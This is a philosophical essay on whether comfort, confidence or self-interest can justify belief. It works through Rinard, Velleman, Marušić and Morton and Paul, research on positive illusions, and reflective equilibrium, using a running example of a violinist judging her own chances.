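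In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), Susanna Rinard argues that we should judge whether a belief is rational in the same way as we judge anything else about a person. If it is rational to wear a raincoat whenever doing so would have the best expected results, the same is true of holding a belief. She also denies that there is a separate, purely epistemic sense of "rational" in which such a belief would still be irrational.

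Rinard's opponents reply that comfort can't be a person's reason for believing anything, because nobody can believe without evidence. In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard grants for the sake of argument that belief requires evidence, but answers that evidence can help bring about a belief without being the reason for it. For example, a man can't buy flowers without money, but his reason for buying them may be that it is his anniversary. Similarly, someone might need some evidence for reductionism before she could believe it, and then believe it because it consoles her.

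A simple model shows what comfort would change. Suppose believing a truth is worth *T*, believing a falsehood costs *E*, and holding the belief gives comfort *C* whether or not it is true. Suspending judgment is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the belief is true, the expected value of holding it is *pT* − (1 − *p*)*E* + *C*. This is positive when

*p* > (*E* − *C*) / (*T* + *E*)

If an error is four times as bad as a truth is good (*T* = 1 and *E* = 4), she should believe only what is more than 80% likely. Someone who shares James's outlook might treat errors and truths as equally important, which lowers the threshold to 50%. If we keep *E* at 4 and add comfort worth 1, the threshold drops from 80% to 60%, and comfort worth 4 lowers it to zero. Even if Rinard is right that comfort makes a belief rational to hold, comfort does not change *p*, the probability that the belief is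 true.

The model also leaves out harms that a pragmatist should count. If a violinist lets herself believe she will win because the thought cheers her up, she may turn down the teaching job. To work out whether the belief is worth having, she needs a separate, honest estimate of her chances, and that estimate may take away the comfort.

Other philosophers defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes affect how much evidence a person needs for a belief without being reasons for the belief themselves. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, discuss an example from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder. Someone who has given up alcohol resists a drink at a reception, but another guest spills wine on them. Their spouse smells it and assumes they have started drinking again. Because a mistake would be hurtful, one might think the spouse needs more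 evidence than a stranger would. Quanbeck and Worsnip offer an alternative to encroachment in which practical factors still shift a kind of threshold for belief. But the spouse's case supports more caution, and it gives little support to requiring less evidence for a belief because it is pleasant.

Appeals to comfort can also confuse two kinds of reason, which Antill (2016) distinguishes in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*. Pragmatic reasons show that it would be good to have a belief, while optimistic reasons show that it would be good if the belief were true. Parfit's consolation is a pragmatic reason, because it came from believing reductionism. Someone who would love to see her dead parents again has an optimistic reason for believing in an afterlife. Antill doubts that pragmatic reasons can justify belief, but argues that optimistic reasons can when the outcome depends on what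 we believe. Reductionism and an afterlife don't meet this condition, because believing in them doesn't make them true.

### Believing a theory and working with it

James's conditions fit actions better than they fit beliefs. The violinist must either apply by the deadline or miss the audition, but she doesn't have to believe she will win. She might think she has only a 20% chance and still apply. If she values a seat ten times as much as the months she would need to prepare, a 20% chance of getting it is worth about twice as much to her as those months.

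Once she has applied, she can adopt the working assumption that she can win, plan her practice on that basis, and stop asking herself every morning whether it is true. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave the example of a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a path with his stick. He doesn't know where the path leads, but it makes sense to follow it because if anything can save him, the path can. He doesn't need evidence that he will reach safety, or even to believe it.

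A working assumption and a belief can lead to the same behavior for months, but they lead to different decisions when a choice falls outside the assumption's purpose. If the violinist signs a lease in the orchestra's city before the audition, she has probably started to believe that she can win, rather than just assuming it. She could write down her estimate of her chances when she applies, so that she will notice if it rises without new evidence.

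The same distinction allows a more modest reading of Kant's argument, in which a moral person may act as if the highest good were possible without being confident that it is. Scientists and philosophers can likewise work on a theory because they hope it is true. But this is little help to someone who wants consolation. She could spend a year working out the consequences of reductionism as a hypothesis and still be as frightened of death as before, because the comfort Parfit described seems to require believing the theory.

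### What ordinary people approve of

Most people say they value evidence. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, by Cusimano and Lombrozo, cites a survey in which 78% agreed with statements such as that it was important to them to be able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. But people may also accept exceptions. In an earlier study by Elizabeth Tenney and two colleagues, participants thought that someone should be overly optimistic after choosing a course of action, when optimism might motivate her, but not while she was still choosing. Cusimano and Lombrozo point out that participants may have assumed that a person who had already decided had better evidence of success, which makes the result hard to interpret.

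They therefore ran three studies that accounted for the evidence each believer had. Across a range of everyday situations, participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that an impartial look at the evidence did not support. They might think, for instance, that someone ought to believe in a friend's innocence when the evidence points to guilt. Moral considerations did this in two ways. Participants required less evidence for a morally beneficial belief than for a morally risky one, much as comfort reduces the evidence required in the model above. They also sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a justification in itself, and recommended the belief even though they recognized that the evidence for it was poor.

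In four studies, Jettinghoff asked people about their ethics of belief. Many approved of letting social and emotional goals, and especially moral goals, guide their reasoning about facts alongside accuracy. Those who disapproved of social and emotional bias showed no sign of a self-serving bias. But in two final experiments, even people who said beliefs should follow the evidence treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral motive to.

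These findings count against the assumption that everyone disapproves of motivated reasoning and falls into it only by accident. They also weaken any claim that Clifford's rule is common sense. But people's approval of a way of forming beliefs doesn't make it a good way to find out the truth, and the participants may not have thought it was one. Someone who recommends loyalty to an accused friend may be judging what a good friend would do, while accepting that the friend is probably guilty. People's approval could also be motivated, since a tolerant rule excuses their own convenient beliefs.

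We also can't learn much about private comfort from these results. Cusimano and Lombrozo studied moral obligations to other people, and Jettinghoff found that approval was strongest for moral goals. Someone who thinks a wife should give her husband the benefit of the doubt might be less forgiving of a violinist who gives herself the same benefit.

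## What if believing something about oneself helps to make it true?

A person's confidence may affect how well she jumps, although her comfort has no effect on whether her soul is immortal. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, which he reprinted in *The Will to Believe*, James imagines getting stuck while climbing in the Alps, where the only way out is a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is hopeful and confident, his feet will be steady and he may manage what he otherwise couldn't. If he is afraid, or has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

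*Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) presents the climber's confidence as an example of a belief that verifies itself. A belief that helps to make itself true is more usually called self-fulfilling. But the climber's confidence only improves his chances of landing safely, and how confident he can justifiably be depends on how much it improves them.

### When only one level of confidence fits

Suppose the violinist's confidence steadies her bow arm, so that her chance of winning is 20% plus half her confidence. If *c* is her confidence, then

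chance = 0.2 + 0.5*c*

| Her confidence that she will win | The chance it gives her | Her confidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Too low |
| 20% | 30% | Too low |
| 40% | 40% | Right |
| 65% | 52.5% | Too high |
| 90% | 65% | Too high |

At 90% confidence she plays much better than she would if she expected to lose, but her chance of winning is only 65%. If she lowers her confidence to match, her chance drops to 52.5%. Each further correction halves the remaining error, and her confidence and her chance both approach 40%.

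Reaber's *Rational Feedback* gives a general argument for this answer. The violinist knows how confident she is and what chance that confidence gives her. Anyone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis stated more precisely as the "Principal Principle." So her confidence must equal the chance it produces. The only value that meets this condition here, called a fixed point, is 0.4.

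Because confidence improves the violinist's chance of winning, some extra confidence is justified. If she ignored this effect and put her chance at 20%, her real chance would be 30%, so she would be underrating herself. But the effect doesn't justify the level of confidence that would help her most. Being 90% confident would raise her chance from 40% to 65%, which is a strong pragmatic reason to be that confident, but her confidence would still be higher than her chance of winning.

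If a climber has a 10% chance of making a leap when he is sure he will fail and a 70% chance when he is sure he will succeed, and his chance rises steadily in between, the only level of confidence that matches his actual chance is 25%. He would be better off feeling certain of success, and nobody would blame him for it, but he would be wrong, because his chance would still be only 70%.

Nobody knows exactly how much confidence helps in her own case. The violinist has to guess, and she may overestimate the effect if she wants an excuse for believing that she will win.

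### When the evidence permits two beliefs

Confidence might also have a more sudden effect. Perhaps the violinist plays timidly when she is less than 50% confident, giving her a 20% chance of success, and boldly when she is more than 50% confident, giving her an 80% chance. She would then be right to be 20% confident and also right to be 80% confident. Her evidence about her playing permits both levels, but not every level. At 60% she would be underrating her chances, and at 95% she would be overrating them.

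Reaber doubts that there is an informative rule for choosing between two fixed points. One candidate is to choose the one farther from 50%, because more extreme estimates have higher expected accuracy when they match the chances. But 20% and 80% are equally far from 50%, so this rule doesn't choose between them. Experience can help. If the violinist has faced several auditions like this and lost her nerve before every one, then a week beforehand she should expect to lose it again, and her confidence should be close to 20%. It is less clear whether that record should still determine her confidence when she walks on stage.

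Confidence can also do harm, for example by making her practice less. If she had an 80% chance when she was less than 50% confident and a 20% chance otherwise, no level of confidence would match her chance. Reaber argues that such dilemmas arise only for idealized people, unlike us. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about public predictions that influence what they predict, pointed out that if the influence is continuous, at least one prediction will match the outcome it leads to. If the violinist's chance fell steadily from 80% to 20% as her confidence rose from 0% to 100%, she should be 50% confident.

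### Epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman thinks that people are free to choose between incompatible beliefs whenever they make a decision. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman regards an intention as a self-fulfilling belief, the belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. If the violinist is choosing between the Brahms and Sibelius concertos, she can correctly affirm either that she will play the Brahms or that she will play the Sibelius, because she will play whichever one she settles on. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and she could have it even if the laws of nature had already fixed which concerto she would play.

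Paul Grice had raised a problem about timing. If the violinist will play the Brahms only because she believes she will, then before she believes it, she lacks the evidence she needs to believe it. According to Reaber, Velleman considers it a prejudice to demand such evidence in advance. The demand makes sense for most beliefs, which don't affect the facts they are about, but Velleman sees no reason to extend it to beliefs that do. Reaber is sympathetic, because it is hard to see how the demand would make beliefs more accurate or better calibrated in these cases.

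Antill, in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), objects that acquiring a true belief is not the same as believing what is true. Imagine that an eccentric will give someone a million dollars if and only if she believes that she will be a millionaire. She knows that either belief, that she will be a millionaire or that she won't, would be true if she held it. But she still hasn't found out whether she will be a millionaire. If believing something involves settling whether it is true, her desire for the money can't settle that question. Antill adds that Velleman's view is unusually permissive, because it allows the same person, applying the same rule in the same situation, to believe either a claim or its opposite.

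This objection is convincing about the million dollars but less so about the concerto. The violinist can decide which concerto to play, perhaps because the Brahms suits her tone, so she doesn't need to discover which one she will play. But this suggests that her belief follows from her decision, in which case she is free to choose what to do but not what to believe. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, similarly separates the idea that a person's evidence leaves her decision open from the stronger claim that she can justifiably form beliefs unconstrained by evidence.

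Reaber describes a case where any level of confidence would be accurate. The king of Mars asks his captive advisor each morning how likely it is that a certain prisoner will be executed, and then has the prisoner executed with whatever probability she gives. At first the advisor might try to predict the outcome, but after many days she might think of herself as deciding it. An audition is different because the panel and the other players also affect the result, so the violinist can't decide to win, even if Velleman is right about decisions.

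### Resolutions and grit

Some goals are more within the violinist's control than winning but less than choosing a concerto. Suppose she resolves to practice every day for six months. She has made the same resolution in five earlier years and kept it once. She has to work out whether to believe she will keep it this time.

Berislav Marušić thinks the violinist should believe she will do what she resolves to do, if she is sincere. According to Morton and Paul's *Grit* (2019), he argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that someone who resolves to do something without believing she will do it is in bad faith. His view covers actions that are up to us, meaning those we won't fail at as long as we keep trying. We should settle whether we will do them by asking whether they are worthwhile, not by predicting our own behavior. The violinist's four failures still matter as signs of how difficult the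 task is. They may give her a reason to book a practice room, or not to make the resolution at all, but she shouldn't use them to predict that she will fail.

Morton and Paul reply that people often can't tell whether success is up to them. A strong student who starts a PhD with full funding doesn't yet know whether hard work will be enough. She can sincerely commit to the degree, even turning down a well-paid job and moving across the country for it, while remaining unsure that she will finish. They think she needs to believe only that success is possible.

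Their own account concerns grit, the capacity to persevere with difficult long-term goals. They argue that equally rational people can differ in how much new evidence they require before changing their minds, and that someone committed to a goal may reasonably require more. For example, one disastrous grade on an English paper may be enough for a student to rule out majoring in English. Once she has chosen physics, one bad exam should change how she studies, but it shouldn't convince her that she can't do physics. Otherwise she would give up on anything difficult at the first setback.

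Morton and Paul argue that committing to a goal doesn't change what a person's existing evidence supports, so an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes can't justify expecting a world-class running career by resolving to have one. A person who keeps getting bad results must also eventually lower her expectations sharply. They also think poverty can make resilience unwise. A low-income student who persists with a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to respond quickly to early signs of trouble.

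In his reply, *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Even if both are committed and have similar odds, only the student seems rational to persist. Marušić thinks this is because her efforts affect the outcome, so freedom rather than commitment justifies her resilience. He also argues that Morton and Paul's rule has an odd consequence. The less someone looks into a project beforehand, the more room she has to be resilient later, because a commitment doesn't change how she should read evidence she has already considered.

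Morton and Paul could answer that the gambler has overwhelming evidence about slot machines, which he could not discount under any reasonable standard. The charge that they reward ignorance is harder to answer. They could say that it is unreasonable to commit to a major project without investigating it, but this would be a separate rule about when to commit.

Marušić's view has its own difficulty with people who know their weaknesses. Stephen White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require taking account of the predictable ways they go wrong. He defends this against the objection that people who predict their own voluntary conduct are evading responsibility for it. The violinist, for example, may have reason to give up the teaching job only if she will practice every day. She then needs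 to know how likely that is, and her one success in five attempts is relevant. If she treated the four failures only as signs of difficulty, she would learn that she needs to try harder, but not how much to risk on succeeding.

These views differ most over the resolution to practice. Marušić thinks the violinist should believe that she will keep it despite her record, while Morton and Paul think she can doubt that she will and still commit to it. On both views, wanting to win is not enough to justify believing that she will. Marušić allows her to think about her future differently from an impartial observer only as far as that future is up to her. Morton and Paul allow her only to be slower to give up confidence that her evidence supported.

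She may also be able to persevere without resilient beliefs. In *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022), Catherine Rioux argues that people can persevere by hoping to achieve something through their own efforts. Morton and Paul worry that this would leave the violinist with two conflicting attitudes to the same question, as if she said she was hopeful although there was very little hope. But her hope, like the working assumption described earlier, could guide her practice without affecting her decision about the job.

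### Do flattering beliefs help?

The examples so far assume that confidence improves performance. It might do so by keeping people from giving up. Morton and Paul cite a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker of a spatial reasoning test on which men usually outscore women. The difference nearly disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, which kept less confident people from skipping questions they were unsure about. This suggests that people who lack confidence can sometimes get its benefit by making themselves try anyway.

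Psychologists have mostly studied whether flattering beliefs about oneself make people happier or mentally healthier, not whether holding such beliefs helps make them true. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically have "positive illusions," meaning that they overrate themselves, exaggerate how much control they have and are too optimistic about the future. Taylor and Brown thought these illusions helped people be happy, care about others and work productively.

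Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed this in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994), arguing that neither the logic nor the evidence supported such a broad claim. One problem was that many of the studies had no good independent measure of what the participants were really like. Someone who describes herself as talented may be as talented as she thinks, in which case she has no illusion about her talent.

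Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, combined 299 samples with 126,916 participants. People with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be better adjusted, meaning more satisfied with life, in better moods and less depressed. This held across sexes, ages and cultures, and such views also predicted better adjustment later on. The social benefits were more mixed. People with these views made a good impression on those who had just met them, but not on those who had known them for a long time. Those who exaggerated qualities such as competence tended to seem more capable to others but less warm.

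The blog Replication Index criticizes studies in which participants rate both themselves and their own well-being, because someone who tends to describe everything about herself favorably will claim to be both talented and happy, even if neither causes the other. The blog also cites a study by Taylor in which positive illusions had no significant correlation with mental health as rated by peers, though it describes the study as too small to be reliable. Dufner and colleagues did find a link when other people, including clinicians, rated personal adjustment, so the way participants describe themselves is unlikely to explain the whole result.

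It also matters whether the benefit comes from overrating oneself or just from having a high opinion of oneself, which may be accurate. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared six hypotheses using five studies with 2,823 participants. They measured people's reasoning ability and vocabulary as well as their opinions of both. For most measures, adjustment depended on how highly people rated themselves, whether or not they deserved it. An excellent violinist who knows she is excellent could therefore expect much the same benefit as a mediocre one who wrongly thinks she is.

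There is less evidence that flattering beliefs produce the success they predict. In *Positive Illusions About the Self* (2001), Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer followed college students and found that those who overrated their academic ability did not go on to get better grades or graduate more often. These students also became less involved in their studies, and their self-esteem and well-being declined over time.

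## Does reflective equilibrium filter out wishful thinking?

Believing something flattering about oneself doesn't reliably make it true, so a person needs a way to check such beliefs. One way is to compare them with everything else she believes and change whatever doesn't fit. In a refined version of this method, called reflective equilibrium, she revises her judgments and her general principles in light of each other until they agree. Philosophers use the name for both the method and the state of agreement it leads to. They developed the method mainly for logic and ethics, so applying it to beliefs about one's own talent extends its use.

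### The method in logic and ethics

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), where he asked what justifies our rules of inference. He thought that we amend a rule when it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous, because the agreement it produces between rules and inferences justifies both.

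John Rawls, an American political philosopher, brought a similar procedure into ethics. In his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he wanted to start from the judgments of competent moral judges. As Rechnitzer and Schmidt explain in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022), he meant this to include any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he no longer mentioned this requirement, and he gave the method its present name. It has roughly four steps:

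1. Collect considered judgments, which are judgments made in conditions thought favourable to getting the matter right. They can be about particular cases or about general matters.
2. Look for principles that would account for these judgments.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise whichever seems less credible on reflection.
4. Repeat this until nothing needs to change.

Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match her starting judgments and makes only minor changes to them. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and she may revise any of her judgments. Rawls thought only the wide version provides justification, though he doubted anyone could complete it.

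Suppose a panel at a competition last spring ranked the violinist ninth of ten players. She heard the other nine and thinks the panel judged them correctly but underrated her. Applying the method, she tries the principle that this panel judges players correctly. It fits nine of her judgments and conflicts with the tenth, so she has to give up her opinion of her own performance or amend the principle.

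She would rather amend the principle, and she recalls that the hall was dry. But the others played in the same hall, so she has to explain why its acoustics misled the panel only about her. She could say that a dry hall hurts players with a warm tone and that she was the only one. She now needs three claims instead of one, and she may remember that the winner also had a warm tone. By comparing her beliefs with one another, she has discovered, without any new evidence, how much else she must believe to keep her opinion of herself.

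She might still keep the excuse in a narrow equilibrium, since it requires only a small change. To reach a wide one, she would have to ask what is known about acoustics, whether panels usually care more about tone or rhythm, and how accurately people judge their own performances.

### Rawls's filter

Rawls wanted only judgments made under certain conditions to enter the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up these conditions as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from what she concludes. Rawls also allowed us to discard judgments made with hesitation or little confidence.

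People can often meet these conditions when they judge how others should treat one another. Rawls remarked that the positions of judges, umpires and referees are designed to encourage impartiality. But the violinist always has a stake in what she concludes about her own playing. Someone can judge her own height with little to gain or lose, but wishful thinking is hardly a danger there. When it is a danger, she almost always has a stake in the answer, so a strict filter would exclude nearly all the beliefs about herself that she wants to check.

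A strict filter could still be useful. If the violinist sets aside her opinion of her own performance, she is left with the panel's ranking and her nine judgments of the other players. These suggest that the panel judged well and that she played worse than most of the other players. But she would also have to set aside facts that only she knows, such as her fever that day. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a similar complaint about Rawls's filter in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). A person of color has a personal interest in the judgment that people of color should not receive less consideration than others, so the filter seems to exclude that judgment when she makes it.

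Rechnitzer and Schmidt consider this an uncharitable reading of Rawls. They suggest that the condition only requires someone to ask whether she would agree with the judgment if it didn't affect her personally. The judgment about race could then pass. This reading helps the violinist less, because a wish can also bias such imagined judgments, as we saw earlier.

The other conditions might even make her wishful thinking worse. Wanting to play well can make her confident that she does, while her suspicion that her rhythm drags may be only hesitant. She is likely to doubt herself most on the night after a poor performance, when she is upset, and to be calm again once she has explained it away. If she discards whatever she thought hesitantly or while upset, she may discard her doubts and keep her wishful beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar moral case in which someone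 with far-right commitments feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. The filter would remove the judgments that might have changed his mind.

### A coherent set of wishes

Kelly and McGrath's main objection is that a judgment can pass Rawls's filter and survive the whole process of reaching equilibrium without being at all reasonable. They imagine someone who believes that morality occasionally requires us to kill at random. He might believe this calmly and confidently, while sincerely wanting to get morality right. If he holds on to the belief and adjusts everything that conflicts with it, he could reach equilibrium. By contrast, someone who began with baseless assumptions about fruit flies and then studied the flies by the best scientific methods would have to correct those assumptions.

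Kelly and McGrath conclude that some judgments must be reasonable before the process begins. If so, something other than reflective equilibrium must explain why they are reasonable, and Kelly and McGrath think this explanation is the more interesting part of the theory. Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seemed only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices.

The violinist could have a coherent set of wishes without believing anything as strange as the random killer. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, she values tone above all because her own is warm, and that she applies this standard to everyone. At the competition, she thought the panel overrated several precise players with a thin sound and underrated her and another player with a rich one. The principle that the warmer the tone, the better the player fits all ten of her judgments. She needs no excuse about the hall,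 and she treats herself the same way as the others. Her wish affected her standard, and her opinion of herself follows from that standard, so a search for conflicts among her judgments would find none.

Agreement among her judgments is sometimes evidence that they are right. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that she plays well. Her memory of a concert, her impression of a recording and her reading of a colleague's remark all suggest that she does. If each of these judgments is right 60% of the time, and they are independent, their agreement should raise her confidence to 77%. It should leave her at 50% if each is right only 50% of the time, or if her wish would have led her to all three judgments however she played.

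Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, accept that coherence can add to the credibility that judgments already have but cannot create it from nothing. They therefore require some judgments in the final state to have credibility that doesn't come from fitting the others. They leave open how much, and they assume without proof that coherence can raise modest credibility enough to justify a belief.

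### Wide equilibrium and knowledge of one's own bias

Defenders of the method reply that Kelly and McGrath underestimate wide equilibrium. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that the mere possibility of a bizarre judgment surviving does not discredit the method. Some principles of modern physics also seemed bizarre, and if the judgment about random killing did survive, we should be able to explain why we had been wrong to find it absurd. They also argue that this judgment is very unlikely to survive. Many well-supported beliefs, such as the belief in human rights, count against it, and it is hard to think of even one argument for it whose premises are all credible.

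This second reply is weaker for beliefs about oneself. A flattering belief is usually quite plausible, and the violinist can easily find credible premises to support it. For example, many great violinists have a warm tone, and panels make mistakes. So she wouldn't face the difficulty that would stop the random killer.

Wide equilibrium also lets her draw on psychology, which is more promising. Dunning and his colleagues found that people tend to define talent in ways that favor themselves, and people also examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Once she learns this, she has a reason to doubt her standard even though it fits all her judgments, because she has a warm tone and would benefit from the standard whether or not it was right. She can use debunking arguments in the same way, as background theories about which judgments to trust.

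But she can also use background theories to protect her belief. She may hold that panels are prejudiced against expressive players. Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide equilibrium, required background theories to have support independent of the judgments they help to defend. If her only reason for believing in the prejudice is that panels have ranked her low when she played well, the theory adds nothing to her case. It gives her some support if she has also seen panels mark down expressive players whom everyone else admired, provided she didn't choose those examples because they suited her.

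Knowing about bias in general may not change her mind either. She can accept all the research and still think she is an exception, as many of McKenna's participants did when they reported less influence on their judgments than their peers saw. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also require a person to consider the views of those she judges to be her equals or experts on the subject. This is a check on someone who respects her critics, but the violinist may have decided long ago that her teacher is out of touch. Rechnitzer and Schmidt concede that a person can always refuse to see that her position would be more plausible without a certain belief, but answer that the method still gives others a way to criticize her.

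### The case against any filter

Rechnitzer and Schmidt defend reflective equilibrium but want to drop Rawls's filter, which excludes judgments beforehand if they involve self-interest, strong emotion or lack of confidence. They think people should weigh these factors during the process instead. Nobody can tell in advance whether a judgment such as "I am being treated unfairly here" comes purely from self-interest. Anger can draw attention to an injustice that a calm person would overlook. Hesitant judgments can also turn out to be the best ones. They quote Sem de Maagt's example of someone who doubted that homosexuality was a sin when nearly everyone else was sure it was.

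These arguments concern ethics, but some of them apply at least as well to the violinist. Without the filter, her hesitant suspicion about her rhythm enters the process, where other judgments may support it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt note that several weak judgments can together outweigh a strong one. A late entry on one recording, her habit of avoiding the metronome and a colleague's odd pause before he praised her might each mean little, but together they could outweigh her confidence that her rhythm is steady.

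A strict filter removes a person's private knowledge about herself along with her wishful judgments. If she drops the filter, she keeps both and has to decide how much each flattering judgment counts. To do that she must tell the two apart, and she wanted a filter because she finds that hard.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt do allow that a filter might be justified for a particular kind of inquiry, if we can defend it by a wider use of reflective equilibrium that doesn't rely on the filter. They also leave open whether a filter might be useful when time is short. Self-evaluation may be a better candidate for such a filter than ethics, because psychologists have some evidence that wishes distort it and other people can often supply the judgments that the filter removes. The violinist might reasonably exclude her general impression that she played well, but keep a specific claim that someone could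 check, such as that she had a fever.

### A version aimed at understanding

Beisbart and Brun consider eight objections to reflective equilibrium and look for a version that survives them all. Their version has four requirements:

- The judgments and principles must agree with and support one another, and background theories must support them.
- The theory must serve the aims of the inquiry, such as simplicity, precision or wide scope.
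- The final judgments must respect the starting ones, at least enough that the person hasn't changed the subject.
- Some of the final judgments must be credible independently of how well they fit the rest.

Beisbart and Brun use these requirements to answer the complaint that bad starting judgments lead to bad results. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people could reach equilibrium while committing the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. Beisbart and Brun reply that anyone who justifiably accepts probability theory has a reason to give up the fallacy. They add that some starting judgments may never lead to equilibrium, in which case the method justifies nothing. But they also accept that a belief justified for one person may not be justified for another who knows more. A violinist who had only ever heard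 amateurs might therefore be justified in overrating herself, an honest mistake in the earlier sense, even though her teacher knows better.

Their version seems less suited to a wishful thinker in two respects. First, they assume people can judge reasonably well which of their own beliefs are credible. They point out that everyone except a skeptic has to assume this, but this is the ability a wish is most likely to distort. The bias that Mobius and colleagues found in their IQ experiment was small on average, so the assumption may often be roughly right even for beliefs about oneself. But the violinist can't tell from her own sense of what is credible whether the assumption is right about her.

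Critics also object that a coherent, simple theory need not be true. Beisbart and Brun answer that the method provides the kind of justification needed for understanding a subject by means of a theory, not the kind needed for knowledge. On this view, simplicity and scope matter for their own sake, and a person may sometimes give up some accuracy to gain them. They mention that other defenders, such as Folke Tersman, still connect the method with truth.

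Some questions about oneself are questions of understanding. The violinist may want to understand why she plays well some weeks and badly others, and the theory that she plays badly only when nervous might organize much of her experience. But when she decides whether to turn down the teaching job, she needs to know how likely she is to win. If the theory is simple but leads her to expect a win that is unlikely, its simplicity doesn't make up for the mistake. So this defense of reflective equilibrium helps less with the question she most wants to answer.

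### A formal model

To show that the method is more than a metaphor, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into rules that a computer can follow. They represent a topic as a fixed collection of sentences, together with the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores her position on three things:

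- *Account* measures how well the theory fits her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts or fails to imply something she accepts, or implies something she doesn't accept.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- *Faithfulness* measures how far she has kept her starting commitments. It falls when she denies or drops one, but not when she adds a new one.

The overall score is

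*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

where the three weights, written α, add up to one. The person first holds her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. Then she holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls along the way and that the process always ends, though it may not end at the highest possible score. They count a position as an equilibrium only if no other position has a higher score and its theory is consistent with its commitments.

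They illustrate the model with moral questions, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, but we can apply a simplified version of their scores to the violinist. Suppose again that she thinks the panel was right about the other nine players and wrong about her. Account is the share of her ten current judgments that the theory implies, and faithfulness is the share of her ten starting judgments that she keeps. A theory with one principle scores 1 for systematicity, and each further principle lowers that score by 0.1.

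| Her position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts that the panel judged her correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| She keeps her opinion of herself and adds two principles to excuse the low ranking | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| She keeps her opinion of herself and the simple principle, although they conflict | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

If account, systematicity and faithfulness have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, accepting the panel's verdict scores 0.98, keeping the excuse scores 0.92 and the conflicting position scores 0.96, so she should give up her flattering opinion. If the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the scores are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.96, and she should keep the excuse. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the conflicting position scores highest, but it isn't an equilibrium because her opinion contradicts her theory. In this example, accepting the verdict scores highest whenever faithfulness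 has less weight than account and less than twice the weight of systematicity. A wish therefore tends to survive when faithfulness has a lot of weight relative to account and systematicity.

That is true only because her wish conflicts with her other judgments. The violinist who judges everyone by warmth of tone has one principle that implies all ten of her starting judgments. She scores 1 on all three measures, and the weights add up to one, so her total is 1 whatever the weights are, and no other position can score higher. Giving faithfulness no weight doesn't help, because she would still begin from her own judgments, find a theory that fits them perfectly and have no reason to change anything. Any other simple theory could then also score just as highly once she had adjusted her judgments to it.

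Beisbart and colleagues mention two possible reasons for valuing faithfulness to the starting commitments: they may have some credibility of their own, and they keep the inquiry on its original topic. The first reason doesn't apply to a commitment that comes only from a wish. But the model counts commitments regardless of where they came from, so the memory of an official ranking has the same weight as a hopeful impression. A more cautious version could give some commitments more weight than others, but someone would first have to find out which ones deserve it.

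A wish can also affect choices made before the process starts. The collection of sentences doesn't change, so if the violinist leaves out sentences about rhythm, her theory never has to explain her late entries. She could also try several sets of weights and choose the one that lets her keep her excuse. A person might also stop at the first theory that flatters her, whereas a computer would at least continue until the process ended.

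### What has to come from outside

The violinist can use reflective equilibrium alone to discover that two of her beliefs conflict, or that an excuse would apply equally to players she doesn't want to excuse. She can also find out what her opinion of herself depends on. The violinist who prizes tone might realize that all her confidence rests on that one standard, and so learn what she most needs to check.

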